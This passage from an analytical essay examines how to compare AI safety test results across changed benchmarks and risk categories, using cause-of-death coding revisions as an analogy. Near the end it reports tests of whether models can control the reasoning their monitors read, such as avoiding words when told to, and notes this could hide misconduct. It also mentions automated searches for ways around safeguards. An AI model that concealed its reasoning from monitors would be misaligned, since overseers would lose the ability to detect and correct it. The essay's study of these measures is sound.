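The calculation assumes that the new test is harder by the same proportion for both models. This assumption can fail when the new test covers something the old one did not. In the invented example, suppose half of the new test consists of old-style prompts and half of a new type. Model A fails 8% of the old-style prompts and 16% of the new type, or 12% overall. Model B fails 10% of the old-style prompts but only 8% of the new type, or 9% overall. The conversion would still estimate that Model B fails 6% of the old test, when the true figure is 10%, and so would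 hide that Model B handles the original risk worse than Model A.

This could easily happen if the developer had trained Model B on the new type of prompt. Models can also remember material from an old test, as OpenAI suspected with ExploitBench. On a version OpenAI built from more recent flaws, Astra scored 31.5% instead of 100%, and GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, scored 5.5% instead of 81.7%. The public score was about 3 times the newer score for Astra but about 15 times for GPT-6 Sol. Part of the difference between the public and newer scores comes from how they are calculated, because the public test gives credit for partial progress and the newer score counts only complete attacks. Converting GPT-6 Sol's public score with Astra's ratio would give about 26%, far above the 5.5% it actually scored.

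The estimate also depends on whether the ratio uses failure rates or success rates. In the first version of the invented example, Model A succeeds on 92% of the old test and 88% of the new one. Applying that ratio to Model B's 91% success rate on the new test gives an estimated 95.1% on the old test, or a 4.9% failure rate instead of 6%. Model B improves on Model A in both calculations, by 2 percentage points using failure rates and 3.1 using success rates.

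These comparisons are less reliable when the tests are small. Anderson and colleagues had more than 1.8 million deaths in their sample, but with only 100 prompts in each test, Model A's results would be 8 and 12 failures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer should therefore run several models on both tests and publish the range of ratios.

Anderson and colleagues classified the same deaths twice, but two AI tests usually contain different questions. If only the grader has changed, a developer can follow the health method more closely by having the old and new graders score the same saved answers from a model. This separates the effect of the grader from any change in the model.

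### Remedies and their costs

A published crosswalk between old and new categories would be the easiest remedy. Anderson and colleagues' crosswalk lists 113 causes of death with the matching codes from both revisions. It also kept changes in their reporting lists from distorting the ratios. The old list combined accidents with adverse effects, such as harm from medical treatment, so comparing that category directly with a new one for accidents alone would have shown a false fall.

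Most of the entries in a crosswalk would come from the list of changes proposed for system cards. The crosswalk would show, for example, that OpenAI had merged harassment into hate, and that evidence on data leaks was now under "Alignment". But it can't convert the scores, and some categories have no clear match. A developer would also have to say publicly whether a new heading had replaced a similar old one, which it might prefer to leave vague.

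Running old and new tests together for one release provides the numbers needed to compare models across the change. OpenAI did this for biology, reporting two retired tests "a final time" beside their replacements. Astra scored below Sol on both retired tests (0% against 7.6%, and 11.3% against 13.7%), but did better than Sol on two of the three new tests and worse on the third. The choice of tests therefore affects the comparison, although the different scoring scales rule out a simple ratio.

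Running the old and new tests on the same models takes computing power and staff time. It also has to happen before the old test is saturated. If every model passes 99.9% of the old test, the few remaining failures are almost no help in predicting how the next model will do on the new one. This is a reason to introduce a replacement one release earlier than necessary.

Frequent releases make models harder to compare over time. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists four successive Gemini Flash models dated between May 19 and September 2, 2026. If the tests changed each time, comparing the first model with the last would take three conversions, and their errors could compound. If each conversion ratio were 10% too high, the final result would be about a third too high.

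A frozen test set avoids conversion, provided the developer also keeps the grader and settings the same. But the test eventually becomes saturated, and published questions may enter the models' training data. Keeping the questions secret makes that less likely, but outsiders then have to trust the developer or an independent body. OpenAI considers the general version of HealthBench, its public test of health answers, close to the point where further gains are mostly noise, though the test is little more than a year old. It recommends a newer version but reported results from both for Astra. A small frozen set for each major risk would be worth maintaining, because even a saturated test can reveal a sharp decline.

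The fourth remedy is to map every card to an outside taxonomy. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, publishes a list of hazards for testing chatbots. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes the much larger MIT AI Risk Repository as containing 967 risks from 43 frameworks, sorted into seven main categories. With a shared list, readers could look up the same risk at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without learning three sets of headings.

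The mapping takes judgement. Rao and colleagues had a language model sort the repository's risks into the seven categories, and it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. Many of the disagreements were not clear errors, because a risk can fit more than one category. For example, false content that also spreads prejudice could count as either misinformation or discrimination. Two developers who made such choices differently would produce lists that only looked comparable.

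It is also unclear which taxonomy to choose. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the number of taxonomies is growing and that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. Outside taxonomies change too. MIT researchers based theirs on an earlier DeepMind taxonomy and added a seventh category for failures and limitations of AI systems. A shared taxonomy would standardise the labels, but developers could still use very different tests for the same category.

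### New hazards and fixed lists

The main argument against keeping the same categories is that a fixed list can miss new dangers. The ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases came into use in the United States in 1979, two years before doctors first reported AIDS, so health agencies later had to add codes for it. An agency that refused to change the list would have scattered AIDS deaths among other causes.

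There are similar cases in AI. OpenAI now tests whether models can control the written reasoning that its monitors read, for example by avoiding certain words when told to. With reasoning of similar length, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%. A model that can do this might also hide signs of misconduct. The GPT-4 card had no heading for this ability, so a developer that kept strictly to the 2023 list would have had no obvious place to report one of the more worrying findings about Astra.

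Existing lists also reflect the concerns of the people who wrote them. Rao and colleagues compared risks named by developers and researchers with incidents in which AI had caused harm. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents but got relatively little attention from either group. A developer that copied the researchers' priorities and never revised them would probably keep testing too little for fraud.

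These are good reasons to add categories, but they do not justify dropping the old measurements without linking them to the new ones. Health agencies revise their list and publish ratios that link the old version to the new. A developer could likewise keep a small core of tests unchanged for several years, add categories as new dangers appeared, and run the old and new tests side by side when it had to replace part of the core. This would take more work than the current practice, but not much compared with the testing OpenAI already does. One measured part of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours.
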